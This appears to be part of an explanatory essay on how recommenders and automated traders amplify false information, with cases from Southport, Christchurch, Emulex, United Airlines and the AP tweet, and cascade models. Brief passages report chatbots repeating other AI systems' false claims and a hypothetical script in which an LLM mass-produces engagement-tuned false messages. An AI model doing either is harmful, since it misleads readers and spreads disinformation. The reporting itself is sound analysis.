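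In the next 24 hours people tried to upload the video to Facebook about 1.5 million times, or about 17 times a second. Facebook's software blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload, and the company removed the other 300,000 or so after they had appeared. The software compared each upload with a digital fingerprint of the known video and missed copies that people had cropped, re-recorded from a screen or otherwise altered. Facebook eventually catalogued more than 800 visually distinct versions. YouTube had the same trouble. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Washington Post* that copies had arrived as fast as one per second and that the company had temporarily let software remove videos without waiting for human reviewers.

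People did most of the documented spreading. According to Rosen, a core group worked together to keep uploading edited versions, while many others passed on copies they had found through other apps. Several British newspaper websites published edited clips and later withdrew them. Software carried the broadcast, failed to recognise it as an attack and let altered copies through. Facebook's and YouTube's defences both depended on recognising known footage, so the same edit could defeat either of them, which made this a potential common-cause failure. The published figures count uploads and removals, not views from recommendations, so we can't tell from them whether recommenders sped up the spread or merely failed to stop it.

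### Southport, July 2024

The evidence on recommendation is more direct for Southport, a town in north-west England where an attacker killed three girls at a dance class on 29 July 2024. Within hours, posts gave a false name for him and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker. A website called Channel3Now, which presented itself as a news channel, published an article the same day that combined the false name with passages from genuine police statements. The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could reveal because the suspect was under 18. Riots followed in many towns, often aimed at mosques and migrants.

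The name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and in TikTok's "Others searched for" box, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Both features gave it exposure beyond the accounts that posted it. The TikTok box is a small engagement loop, because searches produce a suggestion and the suggestion can produce more searches. TikTok told the committee that it had removed the name from the box on the evening it appeared, and from search results the following day. It said it would have liked to act faster but had concentrated on moderating videos.

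People were responsible for most of the remaining steps. They made the claim, and accounts with large followings repeated it. TikTok said that much of the misinformation on its platform came from other platforms. Rioters organised partly in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, where members see messages because they joined the group, not because a recommender selected them. A representative of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants told the committee that X had merely carried the message, and suggested that nobody would have blamed the pigeons that once carried messages. The comparison understates X's role, because X also published a list of popular topics. But the witness had a point about the demand for the rumour, which the software did not create.

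False or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post, so one person may account for dozens. The committee also reports that the false name received 420,000 views across social media and had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people. The second figure is about 4,000 times the first because it adds up the followers of every account or page where the name appeared, whether or not they saw it, and may count the same person many times. None of these figures distinguishes views that came from recommendations from views by people who already followed the account.

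Advertising gave some of those involved a reason to continue. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that posts by certain right-wing figures brought 38.9 million views of advertisements on X in the week after the attack, and estimated that these could have earned £27,976 a day. X, Meta and TikTok denied profiting from the unrest. X relied partly on Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The group examined 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts and found a note on one of them.

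### How much do recommenders add?

The committee concluded that it had "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including amplification by recommenders, played a key part in driving the violence. But it also said that the true extent of algorithmic amplification is difficult to assess. The companies keep their systems secret, and outside researchers can usually study only the output. The committee asked several companies for a high-level representation of their recommendation algorithms and did not get one, although Meta supplied some written detail and X pointed to part of its code that it had published in 2023. The second statement is more reliable, because although software displayed the name prominently in the Southport case, nobody knows how far the name would have spread otherwise.

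Experiments can answer the narrower question of how changing people's feeds affects them. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what one would expect if the usual ranking favoured such sources. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party barely changed. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds reduced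 the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, and again barely changed their attitudes.

Bagchi and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the usual ranking showed less misinformation during the study than it normally would. This weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources but does less to explain why attitudes did not change.

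Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) did not need the company's permission, because its 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. The extension used an LLM to identify posts expressing hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic norms, and moved them up or down. After ten days during the 2024 campaign, people who saw fewer such posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a scale of 100, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in affective polarization in the United States. The shift is still small, and ten days is too short to show whether it lasts.

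The Meta experiment replaced the whole ranking, which changed many things at once, some in opposite directions, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of post. That difference might explain why one study found an effect and the other did not, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, suggests a further reason. They assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one moved people towards more conservative positions on several current issues, but switching the other way did not move them back. Under the ranked feed, users had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them once the ranking was off. If the same happens on Facebook, the result of removing the ranking for three months is weak evidence of what years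 of ranking have already done.

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people on platforms with many millions of users, so the posts available to those people, and the counts attached to them, still came from everyone else's ranked feeds. Such experiments can measure how a ranking affects a reader, but not what happens when everybody's exposure rises by an eighth and a rumour spreads twice as far. Music Lab could detect such effects because it randomised whole worlds, but its worlds held 700 people and it tested pop songs. No platform has published an equivalent test for news.

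### AI systems in the loop

One substitute is to simulate the platform. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built a small social network whose 500 users were LLM agents with profiles drawn from an American election survey. The agents could post, repost and follow one another. Their feeds mixed posts from accounts they followed with widely reposted posts from other accounts, without ranking by predicted engagement. The network nevertheless split into partisan clusters, a small elite gathered most of the attention, and the more partisan users had somewhat more influence. The six remedies tested had modest results. A time-ordered feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme posts.

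If real networks behave the same way, reposting and following are enough to produce these patterns, and a better recommender would not remove them. That is far from certain, because LLMs learn from text that includes a great deal of social media, and the agents may be reproducing online quarrels they have read. Larooij and Törnberg had themselves warned, in a critical review published earlier the same year, that researchers seldom validate such simulations properly against real behaviour. The result is best read as showing that simulated users can produce these patterns without a sophisticated algorithm.

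Journalists have documented several cases outside simulation in which one AI system repeated another's false claim. In March 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot incorrectly stated that Google had shut down its own chatbot, Bard. James Vincent of The Verge traced the claim through a news article to a tweet showing Bard giving the same answer, based on a joke in an online forum. Later that year, Google's search engine answered a question about whether eggs can melt by displaying a chatbot's incorrect "yes" from the question-and-answer site Quora.

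A more recent chain involves Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In tests that *The Guardian* reported in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answer to more than a dozen questions. It repeated false claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. A reader who checked the citation would have found the same claims on the Grokipedia page, which would look like confirmation from a second source.

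In these cases, errors passed along short chains, mostly in one direction, and nothing suggests that they grew with each step. Journalists found the cases by looking for striking examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Southport may be another case, but the evidence is thin. Channel3Now's article mixed police statements with the false name, and one analyst inferred from this that the site was probably using generative AI to collect material from other media, which would have made it vulnerable to bad data. The committee reports this as the analyst's view, and a careless human editor could have produced the same article.

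Witnesses also warned the committee of a risk closer to mutual amplification. A simple script could have an LLM write 1,000 versions of a false message, check which ones attracted engagement, and write more like those. The program would learn from which messages the recommender promoted, and the recommender would then choose among the program's new messages, with no person needed between rounds. The witnesses were describing what was technically possible, and no one has shown that such a program played a part in the riots.

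### Where the comparison with a flash crash fails

The most obvious difference between the financial and media cases is speed. The fastest trading on 6 May 2010 took place within seconds, while the claims about Southport accumulated impressions over 12 days. Platforms had time to intervene in Southport but often used it poorly. Meta did not designate the riots under its crisis protocol until 5 August, a week after the attack. Some parts of the media loop, such as lists of trending topics, do run at machine speed, and a trading program that reads the news can act on a false story before most people have seen it. But the coupling is looser than between two trading programs wherever a person has to read something and decide to pass it on.

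It is also hard to tell when a media cascade has begun, because a rumour has no single measure comparable to a market price. Everyone who traded the E-mini could see how far it had fallen, and the exchange could set a limit in index points. With a rumour, impressions, searches, belief and violence need not rise together. Different companies hold the data on impressions and searches, and measuring belief requires a survey.

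Markets can recover automatically from a false price in a way that media can't from a false story, and this difference may matter most. When a share worth $40 trades for a penny, buyers can profit, and their buying pushes the price back up. Nobody earns a comparable profit by correcting a rumour, while people who repeat it may earn advertising revenue. After the Southport stabbings in 2024, police denied the false name for the attacker on 30 July, and on 1 August a judge allowed the press to name the real suspect, who was born in Cardiff. The rioting still continued for several days. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the May 2010 flash crash, but no equivalent procedure can reverse a riot or what people still believe about the attacker.

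Darius and colleagues distinguish systemic risks that strike suddenly, such as a blackout, from those that slowly erode a society. Their main example of the slow kind is social media, where they hold that recommenders and the media together have steadily increased polarisation. They cite this claim without testing it, and the Meta experiments give some reason to doubt that ranking is the main cause. Slow harm would also be much harder to reconstruct than a flash crash, because an investigator would have no specific moment to start from.

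## How has false news reached automated traders?

Investigators can compare the minute a false story appeared with the minute stock prices moved. They usually can't tell whether the sellers were people or programs, and journalists have often guessed.

A news story affects a price in several stages. Someone publishes the story, a news agency, search engine or social network relays it, and a person or program reads it and places orders. The price then moves, and the move itself becomes news, which can bring in traders who never saw the original story. Software can carry out any of these stages. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* describes machine-readable news, which suppliers format for programs rather than people, as one of the newer tools traders use to compete on speed.

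Checking a story takes time, and the price may move before a trader has finished. Dugast and Foucault (2014) built a mathematical model of the choice between trading immediately and checking first. In the model, more speculators trade without checking when news is more reliable. If real traders behave the same way, a false story does the most damage when it comes from a source that is nearly always right.

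### Emulex, August 2000

Emulex, a Californian company, made components for computer networks. Mark Jakob, aged 23, was losing money on a bet that its shares would fall. On the evening of 24 August 2000 he e-mailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a distributor of company announcements where he had recently worked. The release claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating its accounts and that a reported profit would become a loss. Internet Wire issued it at 9:30 the next morning, according to the SEC (2000).

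In the first 43 minutes the shares slipped from $113 to about $103, and few news services noticed because the stock was often volatile, according to a case study published by the Page Society (2002). At 10:13 Bloomberg sent the story to trading desks around the world. In the next 16 minutes 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price dropped by almost $61, about nine-tenths of the total fall. Shares in similar companies also fell sharply and then recovered, according to InternetNews' *Hoax Sends Tech Stocks On Wild Ride*.

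Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false. When trading resumed that afternoon, Emulex shares jumped to $130 before closing at $105.75, down 6.5% for the day, according to CNNfn's *Emulex hoax investigated* (2000).

People relayed the false Emulex release. Staff at Internet Wire accepted the e-mail as genuine, and an Emulex executive said nobody there had telephoned to check. Neither the SEC nor the Page Society mentions trading programs, so there is no good reason to count Emulex as an algorithmic crash. However, a modern automated reader might not have done any better. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three LLMs given the same release sold their whole position.

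### United Airlines, September 2008

The United Airlines case began with a story that had been true when it was published, not with a hoax. In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that United's parent company had filed for bankruptcy. The article stayed in a database shared by the Tribune Company's newspapers, including the *Sun-Sentinel* in Florida, whose website automatically listed the most viewed business stories.

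At 1:00:34 a.m. Eastern time on Sunday 7 September 2008, someone opened the old article. Few people were reading the business section at that hour, and Tribune believed that this single visit put the article on the list, according to domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008). *UAL Story Blame Is Placed on Computer* (Ovide and Vascellaro, 2008) suggests instead that storms had sent travellers looking for news of delays, and that a few of them found the article by mistake. In both accounts, a few visits at most were enough to put the article on the list.

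Google's crawler, a program that visits web pages to find new material, fetched the business page at 1:17 and found no link to the article. It fetched the page again at 1:36, found the link and followed it 19 seconds later. These times come from the crawler's log, published in *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008). The article had no dateline, but the page displayed "September 7, 2008" above it, so Google News indexed it as a new story. The first reader arrived from Google News three minutes later.

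Tribune and Google blamed each other. Tribune said the crawler had fetched the same article a few days earlier and apparently treated it as old, and that it had asked Google months before to stop crawling its newspapers for Google News. Google replied that a new link and a fresh date made the article look new. Both complaints were reasonable. The *Sun-Sentinel* could easily have printed the original date, and Google could easily have compared the article with the copy it had already collected. The list counted clicks correctly and the crawler followed its rules, so the mistake was probably an emergent failure, like the booksellers' prices.

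The article then did no visible harm for 33 hours. Google News e-mailed it to people who had asked for alerts about United, but the market did not react in the first 83 minutes of trading on Monday. Then a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter that covered the bonds of troubled companies, found it through a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008". The newsletter's publisher told the Los Angeles Times that the reporter took the date as genuine (*Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, 2008). The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12, so a close reading would have raised doubts.

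At 10:53 the reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which carried items from the newsletter and many other outside contributors. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) gives the fullest reconstruction of what followed. The shares stood at $11.85 when the summary appeared, began to plunge at about 10:57 and reached $3 at 11:00, 76% below Friday's close. They had recovered to about $8 by 11:07, when Nasdaq halted trading. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2%. Four other large US airlines, which were not the subject of the summary, fell by between 26% and 32% at their lowest that morning.

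According to Columbia Journalism Review's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008), Bloomberg's own journalists ran headlines about the falling price at 10:59, before anyone had established why it was falling, and published United's denial at 11:06. Carvalho and colleagues, however, date the first denial headline to 11:16. The denial could have helped the price recover before the halt only if the earlier time is correct. Even then, much of the recovery may have come from buyers who thought $3 was too low.

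### Who sold United's shares?

Some reports stated as fact that programs had started the selling. HotHardware's *Internet Bots* attributed it to algorithms trading on headlines. In *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, a response to a similar claim in the *New York Times*, the financial engineer Emanuel Derman doubted that anyone would let a machine trade on such news without a quick look at the story. He suspected that hasty people sold first and that programs joined in once the price was falling.

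The timing mildly favours Derman. About four minutes passed between the posting and the plunge, which is very long for a program that reads headlines but about right for people who see one and telephone a broker. However, the recorded times are approximate, and programs could have done most of the selling after 10:57. Lei and Li (2012), in *Short‐lived information and order strategies*, found that traders aggressively used intermarket sweep orders that morning, the kind that explains many of the very short crashes. This shows that the sellers were in a hurry, but not that they were machines, since people can send sweep orders too. It is therefore plausible but unproven that programs traded on the news, although the automated handling of the news itself is documented to the second.

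### How long the effect lasted

To find out how long the false story depressed United's shares, Carvalho and colleagues needed to know what the price would have been without it. They assumed that United's return in any period depended on three other returns:

r(United) − r(safe) = c + β₁[r(market) − r(safe)] + β₂[r(airlines) − r(safe)] + β₃[r(oil) − r(safe)] + e

Here r(safe) is the interest on a riskless loan, c and the three β's are constants estimated from past prices, and e is what the other terms don't explain. The researchers fitted the equation to 15-minute prices from March 2008 to the last trading day before the episode, and it explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns. They then set e to zero and put in the actual movements of the market, airline shares and oil after 8 September to estimate United's price path without the false story.

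United's shares stayed well below the path the equation predicted. The equation's typical error was 1.3% per quarter-hour, and its cumulative error grows with the square root of the number of periods. After three full sessions (78 quarter-hours), two standard errors amounted to a gap of roughly 20%, and the actual price was still outside that range. The gap averaged 19% over the rest of the week and closed only on the seventh day after the episode. From 16 to 24 September it averaged 0.3%.

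Carvalho and colleagues tested several explanations for why nobody bought the shares back up sooner, when by then every investor could have known that the story was six years old. If traders had deserted the stock, the gap between buying and selling prices should have widened and volume should have dropped, but the gap stayed near its usual size and volume was, if anything, high. If investors had come to distrust news about United, returns should in theory have been unusually volatile in the following days, but they were not. Concern about banks might also have held the price down, because United had close financial ties to JP Morgan Chase and this was the week before Lehman Brothers collapsed, but accounting for banks' health barely changed the results.

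The method sets e to zero, so it attributes everything that happened to United alone after 8 September to the false story, a weakness that is hard to remove. The shares closed at $10.92 that day and fell as low as $9.12 three days later, so part of the gap opened after the correction. The later fall could be a delayed effect of the episode, or unrelated worry about a loss-making airline in a very bad week for borrowers. A week is a fair estimate for this case, but it would be rash to expect the same of others.

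### The Associated Press tweet, April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Users shared the message 4,000 times in under five minutes, according to the University at Buffalo (2015). The S&P 500 lost about 1%, or $136.5 billion on paper, according to a Reuters estimate cited by KQED. The Associated Press and the White House quickly denied the report. In *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, Brown (2013) concluded from his trading charts that E-mini futures began to fall about two minutes after the tweet and returned to their earlier level within six.

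*Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) pointed out that less than a year before, the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted that hackers, a fake story on a major news site and retweeting bots would together cause a crash. Accounts conflict on whether machines read the tweet and sold, though Cascio's prediction made that tempting to assume. According to the University at Buffalo, the information reached markets in microseconds, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's two-minute delay unless the programs were waiting for the message to spread. Traders also disagreed. The founder of one brokerage told Dawn that the selling was too fast for humans, while another trader doubted that anyone with serious money would have sold on one uncorroborated tweet.

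There is better evidence about the traders who withdrew. *How many HFT firms actually use Twitter* (2013), an article reposted on a blog, says that high-frequency trader Manoj Narang saw a surge of activity and told his staff to send fewer orders. He was reacting to other traders, so he did not need to judge the news about the White House. Carrier Management (2013) attributed the chaotic fall to cancelled bids and automatic stop-loss orders. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, used data from the Toronto Stock Exchange to show that faster traders gained an advantage by cancelling outdated offers before anyone could accept them and by being first to post new ones.

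Algorithms certainly took part, since people can't trade that fast by hand. It is less clear whether any of them started the fall by reading Twitter. Karppi and Crawford, in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, consider causal claims difficult because events moved so fast and the firms keep their algorithms secret.

### A false picture and a false reprieve

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. An image generator probably made it. One of the accounts that shared it had a paid verification badge and a name suggesting a link to Bloomberg. The S&P 500 dipped by at most about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, before the local fire department publicly denied the explosion. Share prices often move that much for no obvious reason, and the main evidence that the picture caused the dip is the timing. There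 is even less evidence that algorithms traded on the picture.

The false report of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further, and upwards. Shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. That morning a television interviewer asked his economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. Shortly after ten o'clock, accounts on X turned his answer into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. One of the accounts, known as Walter Bloomberg, had hundreds of thousands of followers but no connection with the news agency Bloomberg. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% earlier, was soon up more than 3%. It gave up the gain after the White House called the report fake, and closed 0.2% lower.

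Here the price move helped to spread the story. The television channel CNBC put the headline on screen and later explained that it had been looking for the news behind the market's rise. Reuters then published a report based on CNBC's. A trader looking for a second source could soon have found two reputable ones, but both reports came from the same post. Journalists at CNBC and Reuters spread the error between outlets. The public record of times and prices cannot show how many of the first buyers were programs.

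Investors no longer need a specialist firm to have software read the news for them. Wang and Saxena report that by September 2026, customers of Robinhood, an American online broker, had more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. In future cases, it will be harder to assume that a person read the story before it led to trades.

### Brief dips and lasting losses

Emulex fell by 60% and United by 76%, while the Associated Press tweet moved the S&P 500 by 1%. Automation explains the difference poorly, since the strongest evidence of fast programs comes from one of the smaller falls. The content of each story matters more. Shareholders of a bankrupt company usually lose nearly everything, so $3 was a defensible price for United if the report was true. An attack on the White House would destroy only a small part of the value of 500 companies. Index futures also have far more buyers than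 one airline's shares.

Quick denials helped, though some claims were easier to refute than others. Reporters already in the White House could say within minutes that there had been no explosion. Emulex's executives were only arriving at work in California when the company's shares fell in New York, and their denial reached Nasdaq almost an hour after the release. The tariff report was hard to refute because a pause was plausible and only the president, who announced a similar one two days later, could rule it out.

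Nasdaq halted trading in both Emulex and United, and both closed lower than the day before. The markets that recovered within minutes in 2013 and 2023 had no halt. Nasdaq stepped in only after catastrophic falls, so this difference doesn't show that halts prolong the damage. In both cases the halt gave the denial time to circulate, and trading resumed at far higher prices, but the halt came too late to help anyone who had already sold.

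A quick recovery did not help those sellers. Nasdaq let the United trades stand, and in 2000 it had said that SEC rules prevented it from cancelling the Emulex trades. Anyone who sold United at $3 permanently lost three-quarters of the stock's Friday value. By the time trading stopped seven minutes later, the shares were worth more than twice what the buyer had paid.

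## How does coupling turn a small error into a large failure?

The best-known answer comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began studying accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies industries by how tightly their parts are coupled and by their interactive complexity, meaning how far parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither planned nor can easily see. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because the path of the water is predictable. A university is complex because its departments affect one another in unexpected ways, but it is loosely coupled because most mistakes don't need to be fixed immediately. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

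Perrow thought accidents in such plants were inevitable, or "normal", because complex interactions and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. When interactions are complex, staff need the freedom to investigate and improvise. Tight coupling leaves no time for that, so staff need drilled responses set from above. An organisation can't easily provide both. Extra safety devices may not help either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

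The crash of 6 May 2010, with its untested interactions and a collapse that took minutes, fits this description well, but so does almost any disaster once it has happened. Perrow admitted that he had placed industries on his chart by his own judgement, with no reliable way to measure either dimension, and critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins have pressed the objection since. If anyone can call a system complex and tightly coupled after it fails, no accident can be evidence against the theory. A regulator in April 2010 also could not have used it to find out whether the E-mini market had become more dangerous than a year earlier. Mathematical models of cascades leave out most of Perrow's detail but use quantities that someone could at least try to measure.

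### Counting reactions

The simplest model needs only two numbers. Suppose *k* systems see each output, which may be a price, a post or a message, and each of them reacts with probability *p* by producing an output of its own. The reproduction number, the average number of further reactions that one reaction causes, is then

R = k × p

Suppose each reaction reaches *k* other systems, and each of those reacts with probability *p*. One reaction then leads on average to R = *kp* more, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, counting the first reaction, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R). With *k* at 10 and *p* at 0.05, R is 0.5 and the average total is 2. Raising *p* to 0.09 makes R 0.9 and the average total 10. Raising it to 0.12 makes R 1.2, and the sum grows without limit.

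A cascade can still die out when R is above 1. Wang and Saxena calculate the odds for LLM agents with a branching process, a type of model that mathematicians first used to study the extinction of family names. Let *q* be the probability that the cascade eventually stops. For that to happen, each of the *k* systems must either not react, which has probability 1 − p, or react and start a cascade that itself stops, which has probability p × q. Therefore

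q = (1 − p + pq)^k

and the answer is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With *k* at 10 and *p* at 0.12, *q* is about 0.66, which leaves about a 34% chance of unlimited growth.

So even in this runaway system, two errors in three die out. Three in a row would die out more than a quarter of the time, so a short record without disasters is poor evidence that R is below 1. The average can also mislead when R is just below 1. At R = 0.9, more than half of all cascades end after at most one further reaction, and the average is 10 only because a small share of them reach a hundred or more.

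All this assumes that systems react independently and that each output reaches ten systems the cascade has not already touched. Wang and Saxena therefore offer the model as a description of the early phase of a spread. In a closed group, a rumour soon runs out of new readers. (The booksellers' programs never ran out, because each could react to the other again every day.)

*The unfolding and control of network cascades* (Motter and Yang, 2017) describes other ways the model can fail, which apply to networks in general. A power station may survive the loss of one neighbour and fail only when it loses several. Similarly, a careful trader may ignore a story from one outlet but sell once a second outlet carries it. Anyone who measured her reaction to single reports would find a *p* of zero and conclude that she could never pass on a cascade. Yet she would have sold on the false tariff headline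 of April 2025, which CNBC and Reuters both carried.

A cascade can also sustain itself within a small group even when, across the whole system, each event leads to fewer than one other on average. Motter and Yang recall that gonorrhoea led the list of infectious diseases in the United States in 1970, although the evidence suggested that an infected person passed it to fewer than one partner on average. The proposed explanation was that 2% of the susceptible population accounted for 60% of infections. High-frequency traders who mostly trade with one another may form a similar group, in which each trade could lead to more than one other while the average for the whole market stays below 1.

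Statisticians have tried to estimate R for markets from the timing of trades, but counting reactions works less well for markets than for messages, because the size of each reaction to a price matters as much as the number. If 5,000 programs watch a share price, R is below 1 only if fewer than one in 5,000 reacts to a typical trade. But a thousand reactions may do no harm if they are tiny, while a single large reaction may do a great deal.

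### When falling prices force people to sell

Suppose that each 1% fall in a price causes sales that lower it by a further *g* per cent. A first fall then leads to another *g* times as large, which leads to another *g* times as large as that. Ignoring compounding, for *g* below 1

total fall = first fall / (1 − g)

Suppose each fall in price triggers sales that cause a further fall *g* times as large. If *g* is 0.5, a first fall of 2% grows to 4% in total. It grows to 10% if *g* is 0.8 and to 20% if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until the sellers have nothing left to sell, new buyers arrive or somebody stops the trading.

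A fund that trades with borrowed money shows where *g* comes from. Suppose it owns $100 million of shares, bought with $80 million of borrowed money, and its lender requires the fund's own money to cover at least 20% of the holding, a minimum called the *margin*. If the price falls by 1%, the holding is worth $99 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $19 million, which can support only $95 million of shares. The fund must sell $4 million of shares, four times what it lost. If funds like this own a tenth of a company, a 1% fall forces them to sell 0.4% of it. If those sales lower the price by another 0.6%, then *g* is 0.6, and an initial fall of 2% grows to 5%.

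Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this loop a loss spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. In their model, it combines with a margin spiral, in which thin trading makes prices more volatile, lenders ask for more margin to protect themselves, and traders have to sell to provide it. If the lender in the example raised the margin to 25% after the 1% fall, the fund's $19 million would support only $76 million of shares, and it would have to sell $23 million instead of $4 million. Lenders do behave this way. In October 1987, for example, the margin on a futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. Each spiral worsens the conditions that drive the other, so together they do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

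The strength of the loop depends partly on what lenders know when a price falls. If they know it has fallen only because buyers are temporarily scarce, they can safely ask for less margin, since the low price is a cushion against further loss. They raise margin when they can't tell a shortage of buyers from bad news.

*g* also depends on how much money traders have to spare, which makes it hard to estimate in advance. When traders are far from their limits, a loss doesn't force anyone to sell, and *g* is close to zero. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that the same market can settle into a state with low margins and easy trading or one with high margins and few buyers, and that a small loss can abruptly tip it from one to the other. Someone looking at years of calm prices would see no sign of this. High-frequency traders followed a similar pattern in 2010, except that they were constrained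 by limits on their holdings rather than by margin calls.

Some evidence suggests that such spirals matter outside the model. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that losses on subprime mortgages came to only about 5% of the stock market's value, while the market had lost more than $8 trillion by the time they wrote. A severe recession was also under way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss the spirals caused. For the losses of August 2007, *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares the returns of a typical formula-driven strategy with the price path that an earlier model by Brunnermeier and Pedersen predicts when many traders rush to sell. The similarity is weak evidence, because one big seller who finished on 9 August could have produced much the same pattern.

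The formula does not include time, and it applies whether or not computers are involved. As with the booksellers, speed matters because it determines whether anyone has time to intervene. In this case, that means raising cash, finding a buyer or questioning the price before the next round of sales.

### Links that share losses and links that spread them

Links in a system can spread a failure, but they can also divide a loss into pieces small enough to bear, so removing them may not make the system safer. Economists long disagreed about which effect was stronger. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) used a model of banks that owe one another money to show that the answer depends on the size of the shock.

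In a simplified case, one bank cannot repay $5 million, and ten others can each lose up to $1 million and survive. If the failed bank owes equal amounts to all ten, each loses $500,000 and none of them fails. If it owes all its debt to one bank, which owes all its debt to the next, and so on in a ring, each bank absorbs $1 million and passes on the rest. Four more banks then fail, and the fifth survives the remaining $1 million loss.

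If the loss is $20 million instead, each of the ten equal creditors loses $2 million, and all ten fail. If the failed bank had dealt with only four of them, and those four had no dealings with the other six, the four would fail and the other six would lose nothing. The four banks' depositors and other outside creditors would bear much of the loss. With the $5 million loss, the same separation would have made the outcome worse, because four creditors would have lost $1.25 million each and failed, whereas all ten would have survived if they had shared the loss.

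The change is also abrupt. In the example, all ten creditors survive a loss of $10 million and all fail at $11 million. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had suspected this in 2009, when he called highly connected financial networks "robust-yet-fragile". Such a system can absorb small shocks for years without showing how close it is to the threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the usual measures of which bank is most central may pick out the wrong one, because they don't account for how defaults spread.

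This result applies only partly to automated trading, because sharing divides a debt but not a piece of information. Selling pressure resembles a debt, because arbitrage can divide it between markets, as it did between futures and shares on 6 May 2010. But every program that reads a false headline receives the whole error, however many others read it. Adding news links helps only if they also bring in information that contradicts the headline.

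### When two networks need each other

A different danger arises when parts of one network cannot work without parts of another. In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and his co-authors published a model of this in *Nature*, prompted by the Italian blackout of September 2003. In that blackout, power station shutdowns cut off electricity to parts of the communication network that controlled the grid, and more power stations then failed.

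In the model, every node has one partner in the other network. It works only while its partner works and while it remains connected to the main body of its own network. If some nodes fail at random, their partners fail, which cuts off other nodes from the main body, whose partners then fail too, until the process stops. Suppose both networks are random, with an average of *c* links per node, and a share *f* of the nodes in one network survives the initial damage. The share *S* still working at the end satisfies

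S = f × (1 − e^(−cS))²

The equation for a single network without partners is the same but without the square. With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until random failures have removed 75% of its nodes. The pair of networks collapses completely at about 39%, when a single network would still have about 54% of its nodes connected. The collapse comes with hardly any warning, since about 31% of the pair's nodes still work just before it and none just after. Later work by some of the same physicists found that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on a partner.

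These figures should not be applied to markets or media. Motter and Yang observe that models of this family are purely structural, meaning they track only whether nodes stay connected. They leave out prices, order sizes and buyers attracted by low prices. A stock exchange can keep trading when a futures exchange closes, and a recommender can rank posts without a rival platform. The closest financial parallel is the currency programs that stopped in October 2016 because they lacked a futures price, but that dependency ran only one way, and other traders remained active. The model is still useful for showing that two networks can each be sturdy when tested alone but fragile as a pair.

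### Many programs, one opinion

These models don't require the systems to be similar. When systems are similar, their reactions can't be assumed to be independent. The usual worry about monoculture is that a shared flaw will make every system fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also do harm without any flaw or shock.

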